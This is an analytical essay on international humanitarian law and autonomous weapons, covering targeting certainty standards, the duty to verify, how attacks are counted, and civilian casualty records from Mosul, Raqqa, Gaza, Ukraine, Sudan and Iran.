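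Many defenders of autonomous weapons see judgment as a way to avoid wrongful deaths. The 2018 CNA paper urged the UN talks to focus more on outcomes, such as fewer mistaken strikes, and less on human control as a process. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects responsibly designed weapons with suitable control measures to make the use of force more ethical. If they are right about what judgment is for, casualty records and error rates can settle much of the dispute.

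Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the American military to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define appropriate judgment throughout the process of engaging a target. The ICRC also looks for human judgment in decisions made before activation, but doubts that those decisions can be enough when the targets are people.

Human Rights Watch argues that the law requires qualitative decisions that depend on context, and that software offers statistical inference instead. Having a human operator does not guarantee that anyone makes those decisions, because the operator may defer to the software's suggestions or have no time to question them.

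### Objections that accuracy would not answer

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025), a professor of international law, opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on attacks better than people do. Shany values the human capacity to do more than obey. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy washing at a well can decide not to. But the same freedom allows a soldier to shoot a prisoner, so the objection has to be weighed against the abuses that Arkin hopes machines would prevent.

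The dignity argument is that killing a person because they match a pattern treats them as a thing. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert says that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This argument is separate from distinction because it applies to combatants as well as civilians. A weapon that struck only lawful targets would comply with distinction but still, on this view, wrong everyone it killed. Defenders can answer that killing people with a shell or a bomb shows them no more respect.

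The ICRC keeps the two arguments separate. Its position paper sets aside ethics and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Peter Maurer, then ICRC president, based the proposed ban on targeting people both on ethics and on the protection of civilians and combatants hors de combat.

Heller objects that critics who demand moral judgment from a machine are treating it as though it made decisions the way a person does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, answers that critics need not believe this. Their concern is that a machine would take over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgment, a change they think needs its own moral justification. A low error rate could be part of that justification, but it could not show that it was right to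 hand the role over.

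## How sure an attacker must be, and whether a foreseen machine error is unlawful

Error rates bear on whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful, though accuracy alone cannot settle the broader question of whether it is right to let a machine choose whom to kill. Lawyers disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful, when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and how to classify the deaths of civilians whom the user expects the weapon to mistake for fighters.

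### How much doubt the law allows

Under Article 57, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify the target. The ICRC's draft had included a stricter version, which said attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military. As Sari recounts, the British delegation at the drafting conference called that an unrealistic absolute obligation, and states settled on feasibility. An attacker who did everything feasible and still shot the wrong man has therefore not breached the duty to verify. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Military considerations include competing demands on surveillance aircraft and the risk to troops who would have to take a closer look.

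This tells an attacker how hard to look, but not how much doubt may remain afterwards. Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a doubtful person as a civilian, without saying how much doubt is enough. If any doubt at all were enough, hardly anyone could lawfully attack a fighter out of uniform. Sari collects the answers that commentators, armed forces and judges have given:

| Where the standard comes from | What it requires |
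|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol (1987) | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| French and Spanish manuals | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| Norwegian manual | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| British manual | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| US manual | An honest belief, held in good faith and based on more than "mere speculation" |
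| Israel's Supreme Court, on civilians who take part in hostilities | Well-based information, with a "heavy" burden on the army |

If the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the man on the balcony is directing mortar fire, the Norwegian standard would not rule out shooting him. The ICRC's commentators would demand more information, and few people would call 60 percent reasonable certainty. It is unclear whether the British and American standards would allow the shot, because a 40 percent chance of error might or might not count as substantial doubt, and an officer could hold an honest belief despite it. Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

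Some expert manuals set no threshold and ask whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would have held back. International judges have reasoned similarly. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, they asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the enemy was using the object for military action. In an earlier case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the particular target and found none. Amoroso (2025), in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*, describes the "reasonable military commander" standard in proportionality cases as allowing a range of acceptable decisions. If the same holds for identifying targets, two reasonable commanders could lawfully reach opposite decisions about the man on the balcony.

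Sari thinks that how certain an attacker must be depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would pose, and that looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake. An attacker might act on weaker evidence against someone who seems about to destroy a command vehicle than against a suspected courier who will be at the same address tomorrow.

That flexibility is hard to build into an autonomous weapon, because someone must decide in advance how close a match the software needs to strike. Sari argues that software applies the presumption of civilian status when it holds fire below that level. Whether a reasonable commander would accept the level then depends on how well people programmed the weapon. But the level will not rise when the military advantage is small unless someone has programmed it to. A software confidence score of 90 percent also does not mean that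 nine out of ten people the weapon flags are fighters, because that share depends on how many of the people in view are fighters.

### Sari's account of the duty to verify

Whatever the standard, the attacker must meet it for a particular person or object. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the actual things that force will hit. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still determine whether the vehicle in view is a launcher or a truck. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the defense relied on the character of the zones where the attacks took place. The judges applied the same principle and held that the distinction must be made case by case.

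Sari shows how the four parts of verification (gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling it out) fit into NATO's procedure for planned strikes. Analysts find a possible target and build a file on it. Others check the intelligence, and reviewers decide whether the target is a lawful military objective. A commander then approves the strike, and those carrying it out confirm that what they see matches the file. Verification is complete only after this final check, because the legal review may happen weeks before the strike and the reviewers see only the file. The British manual therefore tells planners to keep reviewing their target lists, since a headquarters may stop being a military objective once the unit inside moves out.

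An autonomous weapon takes over at least the final check of a target, and the difficulty of that check depends on the weapon. Before launching a Harpy, the operator has already decided that hostile air-defense radars are lawful targets, which signals identify them, and how closely a signal must match. The Harpy searches for those signals, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Because the signal defines the category of target, the machine has little left to determine.

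Sari's second example is modeled on Israel's Spice-250, a guided bomb with image-recognition software. Sari imagines such a weapon searching an area for air-defense vehicles and self-propelled guns, choosing among those it finds and tracking one until impact. It would recognize them by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, so its reliability would depend on how well the features match those facts. If the weapon could also change the features by itself, it would be hard to say whether it was applying a legal classification or making a new one.

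Both examples involve objects, and a hostile radar signal is strong evidence of a hostile radar. The features a sensor detects would be a much poorer guide to whether a person in a city is a lawful target, because someone holding a long object may be a fighter, a shop guard or a plumber.

Other duties also depend on knowing the target. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before knowing what the weapon will strike and who is nearby. Sari therefore argues that proportionality, the choice of the least harmful method and the choice between several possible targets all remain open after activation. There are three ways to meet these duties:

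- The weapon sends what it senses to a person, who makes the judgment. This slows the attack.
- The software makes the judgment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not up to this.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This greatly limits its military use.

A weapon that broke off in this way would rarely fire on the gunner's street, where there are families above and below the firing position and a woman is walking past.

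Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for people. The ICRC lets machines do technical work and leaves legal judgments to humans, but Sari doubts that the two can be separated. Comparing a sensor reading with a target profile, to a set level of confidence, is already part of verifying the target. But if a person could feasibly do some of the verifying with greater confidence than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" includes using that person, other things being equal. An attacker may leave all verification to the machine only if the machine can meet the required standard of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

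Amoroso also holds that the law requires human involvement where it makes targeting more accurate, but is more definite about cities. In Amoroso's view, only people can currently make the judgments that urban fighting demands reliably, so a human commander must make the critical decisions at the planning stage. Weapons that find their own targets belong, in principle, in places such as deserts and the sea, where civilians are absent or clearly separate from the targets.

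### When the attack begins

Many of these duties apply to each attack, so it matters what counts as one. Additional Protocol I defines an attack but does not specify how to count attacks when a weapon goes on striking after a single activation. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives an example. A commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. Three hours later the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The commander has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts, eight if each target counts and two if each activation counts.

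Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the institute, counts five attacks, which is consistent with treating the platoon as one attack and the tanks on separate routes as four. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Kwik argues that counting every shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons, while counting only activations would let them operate extensively on a single decision. Kwik would group strikes close together in time and space into one attack. The grouping determines how often the commander must verify targets again or consider canceling, and which strikes the commander may weigh together for proportionality. A munition that searched several streets for twenty minutes would probably carry out more than one attack.

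The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and it counts each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. Because each attack begins at activation, the user must foresee every later strike. The ICRC lets the user consider the military advantage of several strikes together only when they are related, such as strikes by loitering munitions on the radars of one air-defense system. Wood also holds that the attack begins at launch, but infers from this that the user should answer for the deployment as a whole, judged by what it could reasonably be expected to do.

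The disagreement about timing matters less for duties after launch. Article 57 requires attackers to call off an attack that proves unlawful. The ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are never a sufficient precaution, and it wants users to be able to watch the weapon and intervene. Sari also recognizes duties that continue until the strike, but would let a machine perform some of them.

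The ICRC and Sari differ more on what the user must know at launch. The ICRC wants the user to judge in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, but it does not demand perfection. It asks users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and describes strikes on tanks and radars as lower-risk, not risk-free. Under Sari's approach, the user must know that the type of target is lawful, that the profile represents it well, and that a person or machine will complete the verification to the required standard.

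### The command center

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood imagines an enemy command center in a city. Most people inside are military, but five to ten are usually civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door during the day. Wood assumes, for illustration, that the center is important enough for up to twenty civilian deaths to be proportionate.

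The attacker has two weapons. A precision-guided bomb would destroy the building and kill everyone inside, with a small risk to the office workers. A small drone armed with a gun would enter and shoot the people its software identified as fighters. The drone recognizes combat dress very reliably but weapons less so, and it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood therefore expects it to kill three to five civilians as well as every soldier, and the attacker knows this beforehand.

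Wood argues that using the drone does not breach distinction, because the attacker directs it at the command center, a lawful target, just as the attacker would direct the bomb. If the drone's inability to tell some civilians from soldiers made the attack unlawful, bombing would be even more clearly unlawful, because the bomb cannot tell anyone apart. Wood also argues that no one breaches the law at any point. The attacker has the same purpose with either weapon, and the drone cannot breach the law because it is not an agent. Wood therefore treats the three to five deaths as incidental harm. They are well below twenty, and probably fewer than the bomb would cause.

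Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons that minimize incidental harm. Wood allows one possible exception, if the attacker needs to save the drone for another mission. Wood acknowledges that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would consider even bombing the center a breach of distinction if destroying it necessarily meant killing the civilians inside. Wood rejects that view because it would reward armies for hiding behind civilians.

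This argument is partly persuasive. The law allows attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians, and it would be strange if the law required the deadlier weapon. But the drone is bad at identifying civilians. If there were five inside, it might shoot all of them, so it compares well only with a weapon that kills everyone inside.

### Why the deaths may not be incidental

The bomb kills a civilian because of where they are, whereas the drone shoots the secretary because its software has misidentified the secretary as a fighter. On the ICRC's way of counting attacks, that shot is an attack of its own, and its target is a civilian. Wood avoids this result by treating the whole building as the target, although the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one by one. The judges in the Sarajevo case refused to let the character of a zone decide the status of the people in it.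 A building is much smaller than a zone, but if its military use made every mistaken shot inside it incidental, it is not obvious why the same reasoning would not extend to a larger area.

The people who plan the attack may be the answer to Wood's question about who commits the breach. They have the duty to verify, which on Sari's account applies to each person the weapon will strike. Planners who confirm that the building is a command center have verified the building, but not the secretary. If they knew that the software confused telephones with pistols and arranged no better check, they failed in that duty before launch. Whether that failure would also be a crime is a separate question.

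The example also leaves out most of the options a real commander would have. Attacking at night might avoid the office workers and some of the civilian staff. An operator might watch the drone's camera and approve each shot. The ICRC says precautions may require using a different weapon if that would let someone intervene and reduce civilian harm. But walls or jamming might cut the radio link, in which case the autonomous drone could still be the best choice.

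By Wood's description, the drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, and its mistakes come from trying to recognize weapons. Even without a radio link, an attacker could simply set it to fire only at people in combat dress, and could expect to kill the same soldiers while sparing most or all of the cleaners and secretaries. On these facts, the duty to minimize harm would require that setting, and the three to five deaths would be avoidable.

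The ICRC's position conflicts with Wood's most directly when civilians can be expected to match the target profile. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to send a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. Wood would allow an attack on tanks despite a similar risk to construction vehicles if the military advantage were great enough. The ICRC's approach rules out that weighing, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful however valuable the target.

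Taken literally, though, the ICRC's example would make every patrol indiscriminate, since armies know that their soldiers will sometimes shoot civilians by mistake, as US forces did in Afghanistan. Nobody accepts that conclusion, because soldiers are supposed to check each target, and some mistakes remain even when they do everything feasible. This suggests a line between those mistakes and ones the attacker could have prevented. Article 57 supports that line, but neither Wood nor the ICRC draws it in these terms, and both argue from the general rules without a court decision on such a weapon.

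### Testing a proposed use

A lawyer who accepted Wood's reading would first ask what the specific military objective is and what limits keep the weapon there. The lawyer would then estimate all expected civilian deaths, including bystanders and people the weapon will mistake for fighters, and compare them with the military advantage. Finally, the lawyer would ask whether any feasible alternative would kill fewer civilians. The command-center drone passes the first two steps, and passes the third if the bomb is the only alternative. The munition that circles a district for twenty minutes looking for people with long weapons has trouble at the first step, because its user has specified a kind of person rather than a specific objective.

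Under the ICRC's reading, the lawyer would list everyone and everything in the area that might match the target profile while the weapon is active. If a civilian or a wounded fighter could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, the lawyer would advise against the attack, however important the target. Both the drone and the munition fail this test. If a weapon passed, every possible strike would still have to meet the rules on proportionality and precautions.

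On Sari's reading, the lawyer must ask who or what will carry out each of the four parts of verification, and whether the result will be certain enough for the particular person about to be shot. The lawyer must also ask whether a human could feasibly do better, and who will weigh the harm to bystanders once the weapon has found its target. The drone could pass this test when it flags people in combat dress, but not when it flags people only because of what they are holding. The munition would fail in the case of the plumber with the pipe, unless its profile required much more than an outline, such as proof that the person was firing.

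## What killed civilians in recent city battles

Every legal test of a planned strike depends on a forecast of which civilians it will kill and how. Records of recent city battles are the best basis for that forecast, although nobody has a complete count of the civilian deaths in any of them. Household surveys miss families in which nobody survived. Morgue lists leave out bodies still under the rubble and can mix fighters with civilians. Armies mostly count only the deaths they have investigated and accepted. Most of these records give a cause of death, such as an air strike or a gunshot, and sometimes the side responsible, but not what the attacker was aiming at or believed about the people there.

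### Mosul, 2016–17

The Islamic State group (ISIS) seized Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. Iraqi forces, backed by the aircraft and artillery of a US-led coalition, attacked on 17 October 2016, when an estimated 1.5 million people lived in the city. They took the east by late January 2017 but did not take the west, including the crowded Old City, until that summer.

*Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation* (Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham, 2018) provides the most systematic evidence, from a survey of 1,202 households with 7,559 members. Four doctors from Mosul went door to door in 40 randomly chosen neighborhoods, interviewing about 30 households in each. They surveyed the east of the city in March 2017 and the west that July. The households had lost 628 members since June 2014, 505 of them to violence. Relatives attributed 201 of the violent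 deaths to air strikes, 172 to explosions and 86 to gunshots.

Most of the deaths came during the offensive. While ISIS alone held the city, about 0.7 of every 1,000 men and boys and 0.5 of every 1,000 women and girls died each month. During the nine months of fighting, the rates rose to 13.4 and 8.3. The modest gap between the male and female rates is consistent with weapons that kill whoever is in the house. The interviewers did not try to identify former ISIS supporters, so some of the men may have been fighters.

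The survey's main weakness is survivor bias. The doctors interviewed only households that had stayed in Mosul throughout, and they skipped empty or ruined houses. In two western neighborhoods, Al Zanjili and Al Rifaaii, they skipped 30 such houses while looking for 30 occupied ones, but in several eastern neighborhoods they skipped none. Families killed together at home could not be interviewed, so the survey probably undercounts deaths from air strikes and shelling most of all. Lafta and colleagues also think the true number of deaths in these neighborhoods was higher than they report.

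For *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul*, Associated Press reporters instead obtained a list of 9,606 names from the morgue and compared it with the databases of Amnesty International, Iraq Body Count and Airwars, a group that monitors air and artillery strikes. They estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 people had died. Coalition or Iraqi bombardment had killed about a third of them, at least 3,200 people, and ISIS another third. The reporters could not establish who had killed the rest. They removed names that obviously belonged to ISIS fighters, but could confirm only about 4,200 of the dead as civilians, so the total probably still includes some fighters. It also excludes bodies that rescuers had not yet dug out.

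Other counts are lower, partly because they measure different things. Airwars estimated in *Counting the dead in Mosul* (2018) that coalition strikes alone likely killed 1,066 to 1,579 civilians, and called that estimate conservative. The coalition had accepted responsibility for 352 deaths. National Public Radio found 4,865 names on death certificates from the months of the battle. Iraq's prime minister told the Associated Press that 1,260 civilians had died, well below the number of confirmed civilians in the morgue's records.

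Civilians died at a faster rate after the battle for Mosul crossed the Tigris into the west of the city. By the Associated Press tally, coalition or Iraqi munitions killed at least 576 civilians in the first four months of the battle and nearly 2,400 in the next five. Several things changed at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. The west was more densely built, and ISIS had forced thousands of civilians to move there with it. The Iraqi government had earlier told families to stay at home. In late December the Pentagon let more ground commanders call in air strikes, with less oversight. Iraq's elite counterterrorism troops, whom journalists described as relatively careful, had taken heavy losses, and less well-trained units such as the Federal Police took over much of the fighting. Reporters told Airwars that some Iraqi units fired crude rockets into narrow streets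 full of people.

Most civilians killed in west Mosul died under collapsed buildings. The journalist Mike Giglio, who was with Iraqi troops, saw an ISIS fighter fire an anti-tank missile from a tunnel in the street. An air strike hit the tunnel and knocked down one or two houses. In another case, according to a survivor, a strike aimed at a fighter on a family's roof killed eleven of her relatives. In both cases the attackers had correctly identified a fighter.

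ISIS also killed civilians on purpose. The UN estimated that the group executed at least 741 during the battle. Its snipers shot people who tried to flee, and witnesses described fighters welding shut the doors of occupied houses.

### Raqqa, 2017

Between June and October 2017 the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, took Raqqa from ISIS with coalition support. The United States carried out an estimated 95 percent of the air strikes and all of the artillery strikes, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (Tritten, 2022).

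The American military has acknowledged that its fire in Raqqa "more likely than not" killed 178 civilians. Amnesty International and Airwars estimated that the coalition as a whole killed at least 1,600, according to The Intercept's *Coalition airstrikes in Raqqa killed at least 1,600 civilians* (2019). Amnesty's researchers visited 42 strike sites and interviewed 112 residents for *War of annihilation* (2018), and Airwars added its own record of local reports. According to Irving's *Civilian Casualties* (2022), an article for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often works for the US government, outside groups had identified 744 dead civilians and had reports of hundreds more, so the larger estimate rests partly on weaker evidence. Neither the military's figure nor the larger estimate includes people killed by ISIS.

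Much of the gap between official and independent counts of civilian deaths comes from how officials handled reports of those deaths. RAND found that the military was supposed to investigate whenever its operations had more likely than not killed a civilian, but in practice demanded something close to a "smoking gun". Officials often looked at overhead images of a destroyed building, saw no bodies and concluded that nobody had died there. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) noted that the coalition had discarded far more allegations than it accepted, especially for Raqqa.

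The Pentagon commissioned RAND to find out why so many civilians had died in Raqqa. *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and on strike logs and casualty assessments. It concludes that three choices raised the toll.

The coalition first encircled Raqqa to keep ISIS fighters from escaping to another stronghold. This also made it hard for residents to leave, and the fighters fell back into the densely populated center. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports that the researchers thought pushing the militants into rural areas first might have reduced the harm. When the battle dragged on, the coalition opened corridors out of the city on its partners' advice. In RAND's *Sparing Civilian Lives in Gaza* (2023),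 the researcher Karen Sudkamp writes that these corridors reduced civilian deaths, but she does not estimate how many lives they saved.

The coalition also kept its own ground force small to protect its troops. The number of American troops in Syria was first capped at 500 and reached only about 2,000 by the end. Planners had few sources inside the city and relied on aerial surveillance, which could not show them families in basements. ISIS had hung canopies over the streets and dug tunnels between buildings to hide from that surveillance. Kaufman's *US and coalition forces could have done more to decrease civilian harm* quotes the RAND report's observation that more ground troops would have had more contact with residents.

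The third choice followed from relying on a partner with little heavy weaponry. Most air strikes were unplanned responses to requests from fighters under fire, and planners often had only minutes to check the target and look for civilians nearby. The militia's fighters frequently preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than lose people searching it for one sniper. The coalition had given them no systematic training in protecting civilians apart from a one-hour session on the law of war.

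RAND concluded that the United States had followed the law of war and in some respects done more than it requires. Amnesty International concluded that the coalition had failed to distinguish between military targets and civilians and had launched strikes likely to cause excessive harm. The two organizations largely agree on how people died but differ on how much the attackers should have found out before they fired.

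### Gaza since October 2023

Gaza's health authorities had counted 74,812 dead and 176,423 injured by 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report by the official Palestinian news agency, WAFA. The dead include 1,739 people killed after the ceasefire of October 2025. Thousands of bodies remain under the rubble. The count does not separate fighters from civilians.

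Two independent studies suggest that the official count was too low during the heaviest fighting. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*, compared three lists of the dead: hospital records, an online form for relatives, and obituaries on social media. The less the lists overlap, the more deaths are likely to be missing from all of them. The researchers estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the official figure was about 37,900. Their estimate could be too low or too high if appearing on one list made a person more or less likely to appear on another.

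Michael Spagat and colleagues (2025) used a household survey, as Lafta had in Mosul. From interviews with 2,000 households, they estimated 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025, plus or minus roughly 11,600. The official count was then near 46,000. The interviewers could not enter several of the worst-hit areas, though they did interview people who had fled them. They also could not interview families in which everyone had died.

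The number of fighters among the dead is more disputed than the total. Women, children and older people made up 59 percent of the deaths in the first study and 56 percent in the second. Few of them would have been fighters, but the other dead were men, both fighters and civilians. In January 2025 Israel's military said that it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters. That would be more than two in five of the deaths in the official count at the time, but about a quarter of Spagat's estimate.

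In August 2025 *The Guardian* and the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May. They made up about 17 percent of the official death toll in Gaza, which was then about 53,000. Israel's military disputed the figures. The database would also omit any fighters its compilers had not identified. Without a reliable figure for the share of the dead who were fighters, nobody can work out how often Israeli strikes hit the people they targeted. Even a reliable figure would not separate bystanders from people the attackers mistook for fighters.

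### Mariupol, Kherson and other Ukrainian cities

Russian forces besieged Mariupol, a port of more than 400,000 people, from late February to May 2022. By that June, UN monitors could verify only 1,348 civilian deaths, but said the real number was probably thousands higher. Human Rights Watch and two partner organizations later counted new graves in satellite images, photographs and videos of the city's cemeteries. *Beneath the Rubble* (2024), their report, estimated that at least 8,034 more people died between March 2022 and February 2023 than would have died in peacetime. The grave count includes deaths that nobody reported, but it doesn't separate soldiers from civilians, or people killed by shelling from those who died of cold, thirst or untreated illness.

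UN human rights monitors verify civilian deaths across Ukraine one by one, so their totals are minimums. They had confirmed almost 18,000 deaths since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). They recorded 437 deaths in July 2026, which Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* breaks down by weapon. Missiles and long-range drones killed 183 people, mostly in cities far from the front, short-range drones killed 111, and air strikes killed 105. All weapons together killed 54 people in Kyiv and 34 in Kherson, a far smaller city. The breakdown does not show what each weapon was aimed at. A missile may hit an apartment block because someone aimed it there, because it missed a factory, or because air defenses knocked it off course.

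Deaths from short-range drones are different because the pilot usually watches the victim on a live video feed. Most of these drones carry a small explosive that the pilot drops on the target or flies into it. UN monitors reported in *Deadly Drones* (2025) that the drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 across Ukraine by the end of April 2025. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties. The monitors could not review Ukrainian footage because Ukraine had not published any.

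Kherson region had the most casualties, with 179 people killed and 1,481 injured. The Dnipro River separates the two armies there, and Russian pilots fly drones from the far bank. They hit people cycling to work, tending gardens and waiting for buses. Pilots also attacked ambulances and first responders at least 29 times across the frontline regions. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man near Kherson noticed a drone following his car. He got out, pulled at his gray hair to show his age and raised his hands. The pilot still dropped an explosive on him, but he survived.

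Some of these attacks may still have involved mistakes. Men made up about two-thirds of the drone casualties, compared with 50 to 55 percent of the casualties from other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors thought this might mean pilots were assuming, without checking, that men were soldiers. After a drone killed a 71-year-old man walking in Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, the attackers posted a video describing him as a Ukrainian soldier, according to a local official. They may have been mistaken or lying.

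In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that the pilots deliberately attacked people they knew were civilians, that they were carrying out an organizational policy, and that the killings, almost 150 by then, amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and established the location of 124 of them. Most attacks took place in daylight, and in the incidents it investigated the commission found no soldiers or military equipment nearby. Channels linked to the Russian units had published the footage, with warnings that anything moving in a "red zone" was a target.

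This is unusually strong evidence of intent, but the attackers chose which videos to publish, so the sample cannot show what share of all drone strikes hit civilians. The commission also could not check Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones because Russia did not cooperate.

In October 2025 the commission reported that the attacks formed a pattern along more than 300 kilometers of the river and also amounted to forcible transfer of the population (UN News, *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine*, 2025). A year later the governor of Kherson region said there were up to 6,500 drone strikes a week there (Mukhina, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*, 2026).

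### Sudan, Iran and the question of megacities

Fighting between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces began in Khartoum in April 2023. Maysoon Dahab and colleagues (2024) compared overlapping lists of the dead, as Jamaluddine did for Gaza, and estimated that more than 61,000 people died in Khartoum State in the first fourteen months, about 26,000 of them from violence. The lists do not show which side killed whom or how many of the dead were fighters.

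The Rapid Support Forces stormed El Fasher, in Darfur, in October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, many by fighters face to face with their victims.

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. By early April, HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, had counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths across the whole country. It had to work through contacts inside Iran while the government restricted communications.

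None of these was a ground battle in a megacity. Khartoum came closest, with perhaps six to nine million people in and around it before the war, many of whom fled. Greater Tehran has more than ten million, but the attackers bombed it and did not try to take it. The Gaza Strip had a little over two million. An attacker would probably find it harder to surround the fighters or evacuate the residents in a megacity, but there is no casualty record to test this.

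| Place and period | Deaths | Main cause | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul, October 2016 to July 2017 | 9,000 to 11,000, probably including some fighters (Associated Press) | Collapse and blast, mainly in the west; also executions and sniper fire | About a third coalition or Iraqi forces, a third ISIS, the rest unknown |
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | At least 1,600 from coalition fire (Amnesty and Airwars); 178 by the US count | Air strikes and artillery | US-led coalition; count leaves out ISIS killings |
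| Gaza, October 2023 to December 2026 | 74,812, including fighters (WAFA) | Mostly bombardment; no official breakdown | Mostly Israeli forces |
| Mariupol, March 2022 to February 2023 | At least 8,034 above the peacetime level (Human Rights Watch) | Bombardment and siege, not separated | Russian forces carried out both; no attribution of individual deaths |
| Kherson region, short-range drones to April 2025 | 179 verified (*Deadly Drones*) | Strikes by pilots with live video | Russian forces |
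| Khartoum State, April 2023 to June 2024 | More than 61,000, about 26,000 from violence (Dahab and colleagues) | Violence, disease and hunger | Army and Rapid Support Forces, not separated |
| El Fasher, October 2025 | More than 6,000 in three days (UN human rights office) | Killings during the capture of the city | Rapid Support Forces |
| Iran, February to April 2026 | More than 1,600 civilians (HRANA) | Air and missile strikes | United States and Israel, not separated |

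The rows are not comparable as totals. Some include fighters, some include deaths from illness, and some cover only one weapon or one side.

### Which deaths better target recognition could have prevented

Many civilians in west Mosul and Raqqa died because they were in or near a building that an attacker bombed to kill a fighter. Recognizing the fighter more accurately would not have saved them, because the attacker had already identified him. Detecting the civilians might have, but software cannot recognize people its sensors do not pick up. Attackers also would not always hold fire if they knew civilians were there. In March 2017, an American strike on two ISIS snipers in Mosul led to the deaths of at least 105 civilians in the building below, by the Pentagon's count. Its investigators blamed explosives that ISIS had stored there, an account survivors denied. The investigators also judged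 the 500-pound bomb a proportionate way to kill the snipers.

Smaller warheads, escape corridors and a willingness to search buildings would have done more to protect these civilians. Arkin's argument that a robot can take risks a soldier would not is most persuasive for searching buildings. The militia in Raqqa called for bombs partly because it had too few fighters to lose more of them clearing stairwells, and a commander could send a machine up instead. But a person could steer that machine as long as the radio link held, so the gain does not depend on autonomy.

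Better target recognition would also have done little to reduce civilian harm from the unguided rockets that Iraqi units fired into Mosul's narrow streets, because those rockets could land anywhere on the block even when soldiers knew exactly where the enemy was.

Sieges kill people whom nobody has targeted. In Khartoum State, more than half of the estimated deaths were not from violence, though some of those people would have died in peacetime too. Nobody knows how many people in Mariupol died from cold or from lack of water or medicine. Additional Protocol I forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare, but an autonomous weapon's target profile doesn't affect whether a commander lets food in. Sieges also make targeting harder. Sudkamp notes that residents moving around Raqqa in search of food and shelter hampered the coalition's intelligence work.

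The UN commission found that attackers in Kherson meant to kill civilians. The pilots had a clear view, so better cameras would only have helped them find more victims. Kherson is therefore evidence against the idea that a human watching a screen guarantees distinction. It also gives little support to autonomous weapons. Arkin expects machines to avoid crimes that soldiers commit out of anger or fear, but the commission attributed these killings to a policy. A commander who wants to stop all traffic in a red zone could launch an autonomous drone with a target profile that matches any moving car. The executions in Mosul and the massacre in El Fasher were also deliberate, so better target recognition would not have prevented them.

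Misidentification is the only mechanism that better recognition addresses directly, and the records are weakest on it. A morgue would describe someone killed in a bombed house as "crushed" whether the victim lived beside a fighter or an analyst had wrongly marked the house as an ISIS position. The best evidence for Iraq comes from the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited strike sites in parts of the north for *The New York Times*. According to Airwars, they found that the coalition had often misidentified its targets and killed civilians where ISIS was not present, and that the true toll in those areas was more than 31 times the official one. Lewis estimates that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from American operations in Afghanistan, but that was a different kind of war, so the estimate cannot be applied to Mosul, Raqqa or Gaza.

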